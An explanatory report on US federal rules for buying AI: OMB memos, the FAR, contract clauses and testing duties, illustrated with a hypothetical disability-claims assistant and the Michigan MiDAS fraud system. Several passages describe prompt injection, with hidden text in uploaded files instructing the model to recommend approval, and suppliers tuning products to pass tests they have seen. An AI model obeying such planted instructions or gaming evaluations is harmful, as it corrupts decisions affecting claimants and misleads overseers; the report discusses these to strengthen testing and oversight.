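# Risk-management and safety-test disclosure rules for government purchases of AI

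## What does it mean to attach safety conditions to a government purchase of AI?

Procurement is the process by which a government plans, buys, manages and ends contracts for goods and services. A government that buys an AI system can attach safety conditions to the purchase. These may require its own officials to test the system before they rely on it. They may also require the supplier to hand over test results, warn of changes or let the agency run its own evaluations. Sellers have reason to care about these conditions because the US government buys more goods and services than any other entity in the world, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025). The FAR is the main rulebook for federal purchases, and its guiding principles already include "fulfilling public policy objectives" alongside cost, quality and speed.

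Safety conditions are harder to attach to AI than to most purchases. The agency knows far less about the product than the firms behind it, and the firm that knows most may not be the one that signs the contract. In a hypothetical case, a federal agency that pays disability benefits has a backlog and wants a claims assistant, software that reads an applicant's file, lists missing evidence and drafts a recommendation to grant or refuse, which a caseworker then accepts or changes. The agency's only contract is with an integrator, a firm that assembles systems from other companies' parts. The integrator builds the assistant on a model from a frontier developer, a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. The model runs on a cloud host's servers.

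### From need to exit

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a federal purchase begins "at the point when agency needs are established", before anyone talks to a seller. Two April 2025 memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set safety duties at that point and at most later stages. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, and *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) covers how they buy it.

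While it defines its need, the benefits agency should bring together officials from several offices, list the initial risks and judge whether the system is likely to involve high-impact AI. OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output is a main basis for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI meets this definition when it is a main basis for deciding who gets federal benefits, and the label can still apply if a caseworker signs the final decision. This early judgement matters because the label brings the heaviest duties. OMB exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as ordinary word-processing software that corrects spelling, from the buying memo.

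Market research comes next. ExecutiveGov reports that the rewritten federal rules no longer list methods officials must use, so officials might convene an expert panel or hold a "reverse industry day", at which firms brief the buyers. Where feasible, OMB wants detailed demonstrations in conditions close to real use, on networks like the agency's own. The claims assistant, for example, would be shown working with faded medical letters and half-completed forms, which a sales demonstration is unlikely to include. At this stage, officials can also ask, with little effort, whether any likely bidder can get safety documents from the developer.

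The agency then posts a solicitation, its formal request for offers, on the federal website SAM.gov, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023) describes. This is where bidders first see the safety conditions. The agency must disclose, when practicable, that it expects a high-impact use, and must tell bidders what documentation it will require. Firms base their prices on these terms. If the agency forgets to ask for the developer's test reports, it will have to negotiate for them later with a firm that has already won the contract.

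When offers arrive, officials must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". That qualifier gives them wide discretion, and a small office with a deadline and no engineers may conclude that it can do little more than read the bids.

Safety conditions become the supplier's obligations when the agency awards the contract, and the agency will rarely have more leverage than it does just before signing. Under the buying memo, the contract must allow the agency to monitor the system regularly, for example every quarter. The supplier must provide the access and time needed for an independent evaluation, and the contract must describe the supplier's own testing procedures.

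Acceptance is the agency's confirmation that the delivered system meets the contract. A high-impact system must also be tested before deployment, and an official must give it security authorisation to operate. The agency then monitors the system, which matters more for AI than for goods such as vans because the supplier can alter AI after delivery. OMB requires contracts to give agencies the right to monitor, but it only encourages agencies to require that each new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one falls short.

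Renewal gives the agency another chance to add conditions. The buying memo applies to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, according to the OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), and also to older contracts renewed after that date. An agency's ability to leave a contract also affects safety. If only the integrator can read the format in which the claims history is stored, the agency cannot credibly threaten to leave when the assistant goes wrong. OMB presents its data portability terms mainly as a way to hold down costs, but they also affect whether an agency can enforce the rest of the contract.

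### Who takes part

In government, the people who understand AI are usually not the people who can sign contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation allows only contracting officers to sign for the government. Its section *1.602-1 Authority* (2026) requires an officer to ensure, before signing, that the purchase meets every requirement of law, executive orders and regulations. If a safety duty does not appear in any of these or in a clearance procedure, the officer has no reason to hold up the purchase.

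The chief AI officer is the agency's senior adviser on AI. The role predates the current administration, and at least 57 agencies had filled it by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. This official keeps the agency's inventory of AI uses, oversees compliance for high-impact AI and may waive individual safeguards after a written risk assessment. OMB also requires the officer to promote AI adoption, so someone under pressure to clear the disability backlog is responsible for both expanding the use of AI and overseeing its safeguards. However, an independent reviewer inside the agency must examine the impact assessment.

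A government AI purchase can involve more suppliers than the contract suggests. A reseller may hold the contract and pass on another firm's product unchanged. An integrator adds its own software, instructions and filters. The cloud host supplies the machines, and the developer trains the model. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, tried to cover this supply chain in a draft contract clause for large language models. According to PubKGroup's summary, its June 2026 draft named four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider.

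Those distinctions matter because the government has less legal power over companies further down the supply chain. It can hold the prime contractor, the firm that signed the contract, to its promises. For everyone else it relies on flowdown, a duty in the main contract that the prime contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. The Congressional Research Service notes that not every requirement flows down, and that the government cannot directly enforce against subcontractors the ones that do. If the developer breaks a passed-on promise about the claims assistant, the benefits agency has to press the integrator to enforce it, and the integrator may not want to confront the company whose model it depends on.

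### Which instruments bind whom

Six kinds of instrument can carry a safety condition. The table follows the order in which authority usually passes down.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example in AI purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Whomever Congress names, including private firms | The Advancing American AI Act, in which Congress told OMB to bring AI contracts into line with federal AI policy |
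| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies | Order 14179 of January 2025 |
| OMB memo | OMB | Federal agencies | M-25-21 and M-25-22 |
| Acquisition regulation | The FAR Council, and single agencies for their own supplements | Agencies and their contracting officers | The FAR and GSA's supplement to it |
| Contract clause | The agency and the supplier, by signing | The supplier that signs | GSA's clause on large language models |
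| Voluntary standard | A standards body | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts it | Risk-management guidance from the US standards agency NIST |

A rule can rank high in the table without binding the supplier. An order from the president can require the benefits agency to seek safer AI without requiring the integrator to do anything. A codified regulation is stronger law than a memo, even when the memo prompted it. But even the FAR binds contractors only through their contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FAR does give the government some protection, since courts and other tribunals may read a clause it requires into a contract that lacks it. The use memo offers no such protection. OMB wrote that the memo governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a claimant whom the assistant wrongly turned down would have to rely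 on benefits law or some other statute.

Rules therefore have most of their effect once someone writes them into a contract. For example, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft that GSA has since replaced, instructs contracting officers to insert a clause and provides the clause's text.

Changes reach existing contracts slowly, because FAR amendments generally apply only to contracts awarded after they take effect. Agencies can move faster through a class deviation, which authorises them to depart from the acquisition regulations for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking. Agencies first adopted the rewritten FAR by deviation, and the FAR Council then began formal rulemaking on 23 June 2026 with proposals for 20 parts of the regulation, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second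 Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers 16 more parts, including those on commercial products, negotiated contracts and subcontracting. The council aims to finish by the end of 2026.

The FAR does not cover grants or "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement that some agencies use to develop prototypes. Neither OMB memo covers AI that is part of a national security system.

### Harm from a use and harm from a model

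A wrongly refused benefit and a model's help with a cyberattack are both safety failures, but an agency needs different evidence about each.

Use risk is the chance of harm from a particular use. The claims assistant might overlook a second diagnosis on page forty of a file, and an applicant would lose income. How often that happens depends on the agency's forms, its eligibility rules, the people who apply and how readily hurried caseworkers accept a draft. The developer knows almost none of this. A model that does well at a tax office could do badly at the benefits agency, so the benefits agency has to run the test itself, on past claims whose correct outcome it knows.

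OMB tells agencies to evaluate with data they have defined, as close as possible to the data in live use, and to keep those data from the supplier. A supplier that has seen the test can tune its product to pass. The use memo is not fully consistent with this advice. It lets an agency without access to the underlying model query the service and observe the answers, which keeps the test secret, but it also lets the agency give its evaluation data to the supplier and collect the results, which reveals the test.

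Model risk is the chance of harm from what a model can do, whoever holds the contract. A model that can find and exploit software flaws keeps that ability while it sorts disability claims, and testing it on claims would not reveal it. To measure that ability, the agency would need security specialists, many difficult tasks and probably a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The developer is far more likely to have all of these, so the agency mostly needs information about model risk from the developer and some way to judge whether to believe it.

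The use memo deals mainly with use risk. OMB defines "risks from the use of AI" by how they affect whether a decision or action is effective, safe, fair, lawful and so on. One factor on its list, outputs that make it easier for people to take intentional and harmful actions, comes close to model risk, but the definition covers only risks that arise from using AI and affect the outcomes of decisions or actions.

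The two overlap in places. Suppose an applicant uploads a letter with hidden text that instructs the model to recommend approval. A weakness in the model would then damage the agency's decisions. The developer can measure how often the model follows such instructions, while the agency has to work out how much harm a manipulated file would do and whether a caseworker would notice.

### Four readers of a test result

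A duty to disclose safety tests means little unless the rule says who will read the results. The buying agency wants to know whether the system, as configured, is fit for the intended task. It can read confidential material, and it can refuse to award the contract or stop using the system, but it may employ few people who understand a report on cyber capabilities.

A government testing body has those people. In the United States, this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Such a body gains most from access to the model itself, because it contributes by checking the developer's results independently.

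A regulator uses test results to decide whether a firm has met a legal duty. Its powers come from statute, so they could apply to a developer that sells nothing to any government agency.

The public includes researchers, journalists, rival firms and the people whose claims the assistant handles. They can compare developers and press for changes, though they usually cannot verify what they read. Attackers can also read whatever is published, which is a reason not to publish a full account of how someone defeated a safeguard.

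Current US purchasing rules give agency staff and the public different information about AI systems. Under the buying memo, a contract must not stop an agency from sharing the supplier's test methods and results internally, but this doesn't help anyone outside. For the public, most agencies must post a yearly inventory of their AI uses and summaries of the waivers they grant. A disability claimant could therefore learn that an agency uses an AI claims assistant, and even that the agency waived a safeguard for it, without ever seeing an error rate.

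### Where the claims assistant's information goes missing

Before release, the developer runs safety tests, which are structured attempts to measure dangerous capabilities, failures or the strength of safeguards. Suppose one test shows that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in uploaded documents, and does so more often when the document is a long scan. The developer publishes the overall rate in its system card, which describes the model's capabilities, tests, limits and safeguards, but leaves the finding about long scans in an internal report.

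The cloud host knows which version of the model answered each request and when that version changed, but it has no particular reason to know that the requests are disability claims.

The integrator reads the system card, adds a filter and measures accuracy on some sample files. Its bid gives the final accuracy figure and one sentence about the filter but leaves out the earlier configurations that failed. It may never have asked about long scans, and if it buys access to the model on standard commercial terms, it may have no right to an answer.

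So the contracting officer and the chief AI officer work from a bid that omits the finding, and their agency's archive is mostly long scans. The agency could still discover the weakness by planting hidden text in a scanned file as a test, but nothing in the bid would prompt anyone to try this.

Contract terms can recover some of what is lost. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final GSA clause gives a contractor seven calendar days to tell the government about material changes that weaken a model's safeguards or degrade its performance. But the integrator can report only what it learns, and the clause's duties flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If claim files stay on the cloud host's servers and the developer never handles them, those duties may well reach the host but not the developer. An Nvidia executive had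 urged GSA to draw the line there, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That boundary is sensible for privacy, since a firm that never holds a claim file cannot leak one, but it leaves out the developer, which has the evidence about the model's risks.

What agencies learn from using a model also fails to reach its developer. Caseworkers may notice after some months that the assistant undervalues letters from small rural clinics. The agency tells the integrator, which rewrites its instructions to the model. Unless someone also tells the developer, the next agency to build on the same model has to discover the problem for itself.

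## How do executive orders become purchasing rules?

The benefits agency could catch the claims assistant's weakness with long scans by testing the assistant on the agency's own files before caseworkers rely on it. A president's order binds only agencies, so the integrator has to cooperate with such a test only if the contract or the general law requires it. The order's requirement passes through an OMB memo, the agency's own policy and the solicitation before it reaches the contract, and officials redraft it at each step. The duty to test before deployment therefore changed several times between 2020 and 2025.

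### From a principle to a required test

President Trump issued the first order in the sequence, Order 13960, on 3 December 2020. In it, published as the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), he told agencies to design, acquire and use AI in ways that foster public trust, and set principles for uses outside national security and defence. One principle is that AI should be "accurate, reliable, and effective", according to Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government*. An agency can hardly know that a system is accurate without testing it, but the principle doesn't specify who should test it, what data they should use, or what should happen if the results are bad.

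Congress added a statutory basis later that month. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI. According to OMB, each agency must publish a compliance plan within 180 days of the memo or any update, and then every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 extended this statutory basis to purchasing by requiring OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with its guidance. Congress also required OMB to consider the principles in Order 13960 when writing that guidance, according to the statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. OMB would apparently still have to consider those principles if a later president revoked the order.

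Neither act specifies a test. The testing requirement came from the executive branch, starting with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Section 10.1 gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance that included "required minimum risk-management practices" for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order listed some candidates, including public consultation, data quality checks, monitoring of deployed systems and human review of adverse decisions. The list did not include testing before deployment, which appeared only in the order's opening principles, though the order did tell OMB to make recommendations on outside testing. OMB itself chose to make testing a condition of use.

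OMB did so in M-24-10, which its director, Shalanda Young, signed on 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Young (2024) told agencies to test rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. The results should show that the system would bring the expected benefits and that the agency had the risks under control, "or else the agency should not use the AI". Someone who had not helped develop the system then had to review the results. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt these practices or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

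### From the memo to the signature

An agency can't easily do the required testing if its supplier won't cooperate. Ahead of the December deadline, Young could only suggest that agencies ask suppliers to help "voluntarily", for example with better documentation or more testing. Biden's order had already provided for this problem by giving OMB a further 180 days to align contracts with the rules.

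Young signed the resulting memo, M-24-18, on 24 September 2024, again on the last day allowed, and the administration released it on 3 October with the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). M-24-10 had already required agencies to do testing. The new memo, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), required contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI to give agencies "sufficient access and time" for any required testing, including tests that outsiders ran on an agency's behalf.

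Agencies then write their own policies. The Small Business Administration, for instance, posted its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), last updated on 2 October 2024. Young told each agency to decide who would first review a planned AI purchase, how AI specialists would take part in the decision, and when officials had to refer it to their superiors. These choices determine whether anyone who understands testing sees the solicitation before it goes out.

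At the benefits agency, the policy might bar any claims software from launching until it passes a test on 2,000 past claims chosen by the agency's quality office. The solicitation would tell bidders that the use is high-impact and that the winner must make the configured assistant available for 30 days before launch. The signed clause would repeat the 30-day requirement, describe the test environment and specify who pays for a second test if the assistant fails the first. If a contracting officer starts from an old software template and leaves the clause out, the agency still has to test the assistant, but it may have to do so by querying the finished service with the same access as any other customer.

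### The replacement of 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 through Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. OMB's two memos based on the revoked order, M-24-10 and M-24-18, stayed in force for about ten more weeks. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which started a review of everything agencies had done under the revoked order and gave OMB 60 days to revise the memos "as necessary". If agencies could not immediately withdraw an action that conflicted with the new policy, they were to grant every exemption the old documents allowed, a strong signal to use the memos' waivers.

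The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline. Both rely on Executive Order 13960, which Biden had left in place. Purchasing teams must check planned systems for risks to the order's nine principles.

OMB kept the testing requirement but reset the deadline. Agencies originally had until December 2024 to comply. OMB now gave them 365 days, until April 2026, so an agency that had missed the first deadline got sixteen more months.

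Read literally, OMB's two memos on buying AI also left solicitations issued between April and the end of September 2025 without any governmentwide AI contract terms. M-24-18's terms for AI outside the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories took effect on 23 March 2025, eleven days before OMB rescinded the memo. Its replacement, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), applied to new solicitations only from 30 September. Agencies buying AI for a high-impact use in the months between still had to plan for the testing that M-25-21 required, but neither buying memo required them to secure the supplier's cooperation until the contract came up for renewal.

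### The 2024 and 2025 memos compared

| Subject | 2024 memos | 2025 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Category that triggers safeguards | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI, with extra duties for the first | High-impact AI |
| Testing before use | Required, with results that should justify use | Required, along with a plan to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
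| Waivers | Chief AI officer may grant them after a written risk assessment | Same procedure and same grounds |
| Pilots | Encouraged as a last stage of testing | Exempt from the minimum practices if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |
| People affected by a decision | Notice of an adverse decision, human review, and a way to opt out where practicable | Human review and appeal where appropriate |
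| Supplier reports of serious AI incidents | Within 72 hours, or a time suited to the severity, as far as practicable | No specific term |
| Red-team results | Required from suppliers of general-use generative AI | No specific term |
| Existing contracts | Agencies had to update those for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI by 1 December 2024 | New terms apply when an agency renews or extends the contract |

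M-25-21 keeps much of the 2024 approach. Agencies can still waive a safeguard if it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and the wording of these grounds is almost unchanged. OMB also kept the alternative tests for agencies without access to the model. However, M-25-21 no longer says that an agency should use a system only if the test results justify it, though it does require an agency to stop using AI whose risks it cannot properly mitigate. A disappointing but ambiguous result is therefore more open to argument, because nobody has to show from the tests that the system is good enough.

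Merging the two categories also changed agencies' duties. M-24-10 had imposed several duties only for rights-impacting AI, including testing for unequal performance across demographic groups and telling people when AI had led to a decision against them. In M-25-21, OMB kept human review and appeals and extended them to all high-impact AI, including systems that affect only physical safety, but dropped the general duty to notify individuals. Someone refused benefits may therefore have a right to human review without learning that AI had recommended the refusal, unless benefits law or the agency's own policy requires notice.

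In M-25-22, OMB no longer tells agencies to include an incident-reporting term in AI contracts, though they can still negotiate one. Under M-24-18, Young had told agencies to require, as far as practicable, that suppliers have a process for disclosing serious AI incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours of reasonably believing one had occurred, or on a timescale suited to the severity. Her examples included harm to people's rights, the failure of an agency's mission and loss of life. If the integrator had found in its logs that the assistant was obeying hidden instructions and wrongly refusing claims, the reporting period would have begun.

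The 2024 term let each agency define a serious incident for itself, so a supplier with ten agency customers could have faced ten definitions. That was a reason to change the term, but a common definition would have solved the problem without removing the duty to report. The term was also unproven, since OMB rescinded it after only about six months. But incident reports cover what goes wrong after launch, which pre-deployment tests cannot. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said the new approach "removes burdensome agency reporting requirements", but that phrase refers to reports agencies write, and the 72-hour term concerned reports they would receive.

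The other large loss was a model-risk requirement that came close to making disclosure of a developer's safety tests a condition of sale. For generative AI bought for general use across an agency, Young required contracts to make suppliers document their pre-deployment tests, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave), and what they had done about the problems they found. The documents had to be detailed enough for an agency to understand the technical basis of the conclusions and, where practicable, reproduce the results. She encouraged agencies to ask that the documents cover risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. Agencies could count documentation from the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, towards the requirement.

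It would not have covered the claims assistant, though, because the definition excluded AI bought for a specific, narrow task. An agency buying a general chatbot for its staff would have had to obtain red-team results, but one buying software to recommend benefit decisions was only "strongly encouraged" to ask for them. M-25-22 has no equivalent term for either purchase. Vought requires a description of supplier testing in every contract, but that description can cover methods and leave out results.

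Young had said that contracts must not prohibit agencies from disclosing how they conduct testing and what they find. With a small edit in M-25-22, Vought narrowed this protection to internal sharing.

The 2025 text is stricter in other places. Young had wanted agencies to keep their test data from the supplier "to the extent practicable", and Vought dropped that qualifier. Vought's instruction to test proposed systems before award also applies to every AI purchase the memo covers.

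The two 2025 memos define high-impact AI slightly differently. M-25-21 covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for an important decision, while a footnote in M-25-22 describes AI whose output is "the primary basis". The claims assistant's draft might be a principal basis for a decision without being the primary one. Since the footnote refers to M-25-21 for the definition, the broader wording should prevail, but a contracting officer who reads only the buying memo could misclassify the purchase and leave out the testing terms.

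### What a new president can undo

A president can revoke an order in a day, as Trump did. Replacing OMB's memos took until April, partly because new guidance had to take their place. OMB notes that the AI in Government Act required it to issue M-25-21. A president can have the guidance rewritten, but only Congress can remove the requirement to issue it. Only Congress can also end the requirements for compliance plans, which run to 2036, and for yearly inventories of AI uses, which the Advancing American AI Act requires.

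The duty to test has no such protection. A future OMB could probably satisfy both acts with a memo that only recommended testing. The statutory link to purchasing would add little protection, because Congress asked OMB to align contracts with its guidance, whatever that guidance contains. If OMB deleted the testing requirement from the use memo, the contract terms that support it would lose their purpose.

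Frequent changes create work for agencies and suppliers even when the substance of the rules stays the same. The Small Business Administration had a plan for M-24-10 in October 2024, and six months later OMB rescinded that memo and set another 180-day deadline. Under M-25-22, agencies also had until the end of December 2025 to revise their purchasing procedures. Suppliers that had prepared documents for rights-impacting AI had to work out which ones they would need for purchases of high-impact AI.

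No memo issued in 2026 appears to have replaced M-25-21 or M-25-22. The OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026), an entry updated on 6 May, mentions no successor. OMB added to them in December 2025 with M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which carries out Order 14319 on ideological bias in language models. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies for large language models. It expires two years after issue unless OMB's director decides otherwise, so its requirements could lapse without presidential action.

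### Contracts already signed

When OMB replaces a memo, contracts agencies signed under the old one do not change, because a memo binds only the agency. To add a testing right to an existing contract, the agency has to modify it. Unless the contract already lets the agency make that change alone, the supplier must agree, and it may ask for more money.

The same rule can preserve a safeguard that OMB has dropped. If the benefits agency had signed a contract in February 2025 that required incident reports within 72 hours, the integrator would still owe those reports after April, until the contract ended or the agency agreed to waive them.

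OMB treated older contracts differently in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Young told agencies to identify contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by 1 November and bring them into compliance by 1 December. An agency that could not put the required safeguards in place had to stop using the system, which gave suppliers a reason to accept new terms. She also covered systems that change purpose, such as a summarising tool bought for internal memos that staff later use for disability claims. In 2025, Vought applied the new contract terms to older contracts only when agencies renew or extend them.

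How soon M-25-22 applies to an existing contract depends on the contract's length. Suppose the benefits agency issued its solicitation in May 2025 and signed a one-year contract in July, with four one-year extension options. M-25-22 would apply when the agency used the first option, in July 2026. If the agency had instead signed a five-year contract, the old terms could last until 2030, even though its own duty to test a high-impact system would have applied since April 2026.

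An option normally lets the government extend a contract on terms the parties have already agreed, so adding a testing clause at renewal still requires the supplier's consent. The agency can refuse to extend the contract without the clause, but the integrator may doubt that threat if caseworkers have come to depend on the assistant. In M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to make the changes it requires to existing contracts before they exercise an option, while they can still decline to extend.

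## What must an agency do before and after it uses high-impact AI?

The benefits agency has its own duties, regardless of its contract with the integrator. In M-25-21, OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply seven minimum practices to every high-impact use of AI. An agency that has not applied them must "safely discontinue" the AI function, unless it has granted a waiver or the use is a genuine pilot. Intelligence agencies are exempt. All other agencies must first decide which of their uses are high-impact, and much of the compliance record depends on those decisions.

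### Which uses count

Besides being a principal basis for a decision, high-impact AI must affect rights or safety, which OMB's definition divides into six areas:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
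- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The claims assistant clearly affects access to a critical service, because a disability payment may be most of a household's income. Any dispute will be about whether the assistant's draft is a principal basis for the decision.

OMB also presumes that fifteen categories of use are high-impact, including traffic control, medical diagnosis, asylum risk assessments and federal hiring. The category for benefit decisions also covers fraud detection and penalties.

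Rebutting the presumption takes little work. An official writes down why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the chief AI officer, who must give the document to OMB on request and can reopen the question at any time. The agency must publish a summary of its reasons, but nobody outside the agency has to agree. OMB applies the presumption only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in the listed categories, so an agency can also argue that the presumption never applied to its tool.

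In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applied that argument to hiring. It advised agencies that most AI used in hiring, including AI that evaluates applicants, is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to any safeguards.

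OPM's reasoning holds only if the review is independent, which an agency can check. The benefits agency could give caseworkers 300 past files, half with the assistant's draft and half without, and include some drafts it knows are wrong. If caseworkers follow the wrong drafts, the assistant's draft is a principal basis for the decision, even when a caseworker signs it.

Agencies listed 110 AI uses in their 2025 inventories that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many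 more systems, including some that matter very little.

### The seven practices, and what would prove them

NIST publishes guidance on how to carry out these practices, but OMB describes each one in a few sentences and leaves the method to the agency. An agency can therefore complete a form for all seven and still know little about its system.

The first is testing before deployment, along with a plan to reduce the risks that the tests reveal. For the claims assistant, good evidence would be a dated report of its results on past claims with known outcomes, broken down by type of document. The breakdown matters because the assistant can do well overall but badly on one type. If it wrongly recommends refusal in 60 of 2,000 claims, the agency can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 2.3% and 3.8%. If only 100 of those claims are long scans and the assistant gets three wrong, the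 true rate for long scans could be from under 1% to over 8%. An agency whose archive is mostly long scans should therefore test the assistant mostly on long scans, including some with hidden instructions planted in the text.

Second, the agency must complete an impact assessment before launch. It covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, effects on privacy and civil rights, a schedule for reassessment, costs, and an independent review. The person who accepts the risk must sign it, and the supplier has to provide some of the information on data. The most useful item, and the easiest to skip, is the comparison with the existing process. Without the caseworkers' error rate, nobody can tell whether a 3% error rate for the assistant is an improvement. The independent reviewer's objections and the agency's response to them are also worth checking, because a review that raised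 no objections may have been a formality.

The third step is monitoring, which continues for as long as the agency uses the system. OMB wants monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its setting. Each month, the agency could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the assistant's drafts. It could also record which version of the model produced each draft. It should set in advance the error rate at which it will suspend the tool. OMB requires a reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The integrator's switch to a new model would probably qualify, but the agency can only respond if it knows about the switch.

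The fourth practice is to periodically train the people who operate the system on that specific system. To check whether the training worked, an agency could put a few deliberately wrong drafts in the caseworkers' queue, count how many they catch, and correct the rest before any letter goes out. This would be a better measure than attendance records, which show only that caseworkers attended a course.

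The fifth is human oversight, which has to suit the stakes. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe, which here might be a rule that sends a file to manual processing whenever the assistant can't read a page. The agency should be able to show how long caseworkers spend on each file and how often they reject the draft, because caseworkers who approve 99% of drafts in under two minutes are not checking them.

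That kind of checking takes staff. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. Rojas would let AI agents act alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. He works in IT and security, where a mistake is often easier to reverse than a refused benefit. But OPM's reasoning depends on officials having time to review what the AI produces, which is a problem if other departments are as short of staff.

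Sixth, people affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency can use its existing appeals process, which a benefits agency will certainly have. The success rate of appeals is telling evidence. If applicants overturn 30% of refusals that began with the assistant's draft and 15% of the others, the agency should find out why. To make the comparison, it has to record which decisions involved the assistant.

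The last practice is to let staff and the public send feedback, and to act on that feedback. OMB suggests usability tests, surveys, hearings and requests for public comment. If caseworkers report that the assistant undervalues letters from small rural clinics, the agency should be able to produce the complaint, the test that confirmed it and the resulting change.

### MiDAS: 40,000 fraud findings without a person

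In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it had bought from the contractor FAST Enterprises. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records. When the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account the person had stopped checking after the benefits ended. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud by default, as a federal appeals court recounted in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Many of the conflicts were false. The software could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who lost a job in February might appear to have been earning in March. After a fraud finding, the state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages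 and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone between 2013 and 2015, and 85% were wrong, according to Charette (2018) in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. An earlier review of 22,427 such findings found that 93% were wrong. The claimants in these cases had not committed fraud, though some may still have been overpaid by mistake. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

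Testing on old claims would very probably have exposed the fault, provided the agency measured the right thing. Suppose a state has a million claims, 10,000 of them fraudulent. A tool flags 40,000 claims, of which 6,000 are fraudulent and 34,000 are innocent. The tool has classified more than 96% of all claims correctly, which would look good in a bid, but 85% of the people it flagged have done nothing wrong. A benefits agency buying a fraud detector should ask what share of the people it flags are innocent.

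Monitoring that re-examined even fifty findings a month would have caught the problem within weeks, because more than forty of them would typically have been wrong. Appeals helped less than they should have, because people who never saw their notices couldn't contest them. M-25-21 has this gap too, because in 2025 OMB dropped the general duty to notify people.

Human oversight would have helped, but not enough. Charette also reports on 22,589 cases in which people played some part in the finding, and 44% of those findings were wrong. These cases may have differed in other ways from those decided without people, so the difference in error rates may not reflect the effect of human review alone. Still, a 44% error rate with people involved is a strong reason to doubt that a caseworker's signature makes a system safe.

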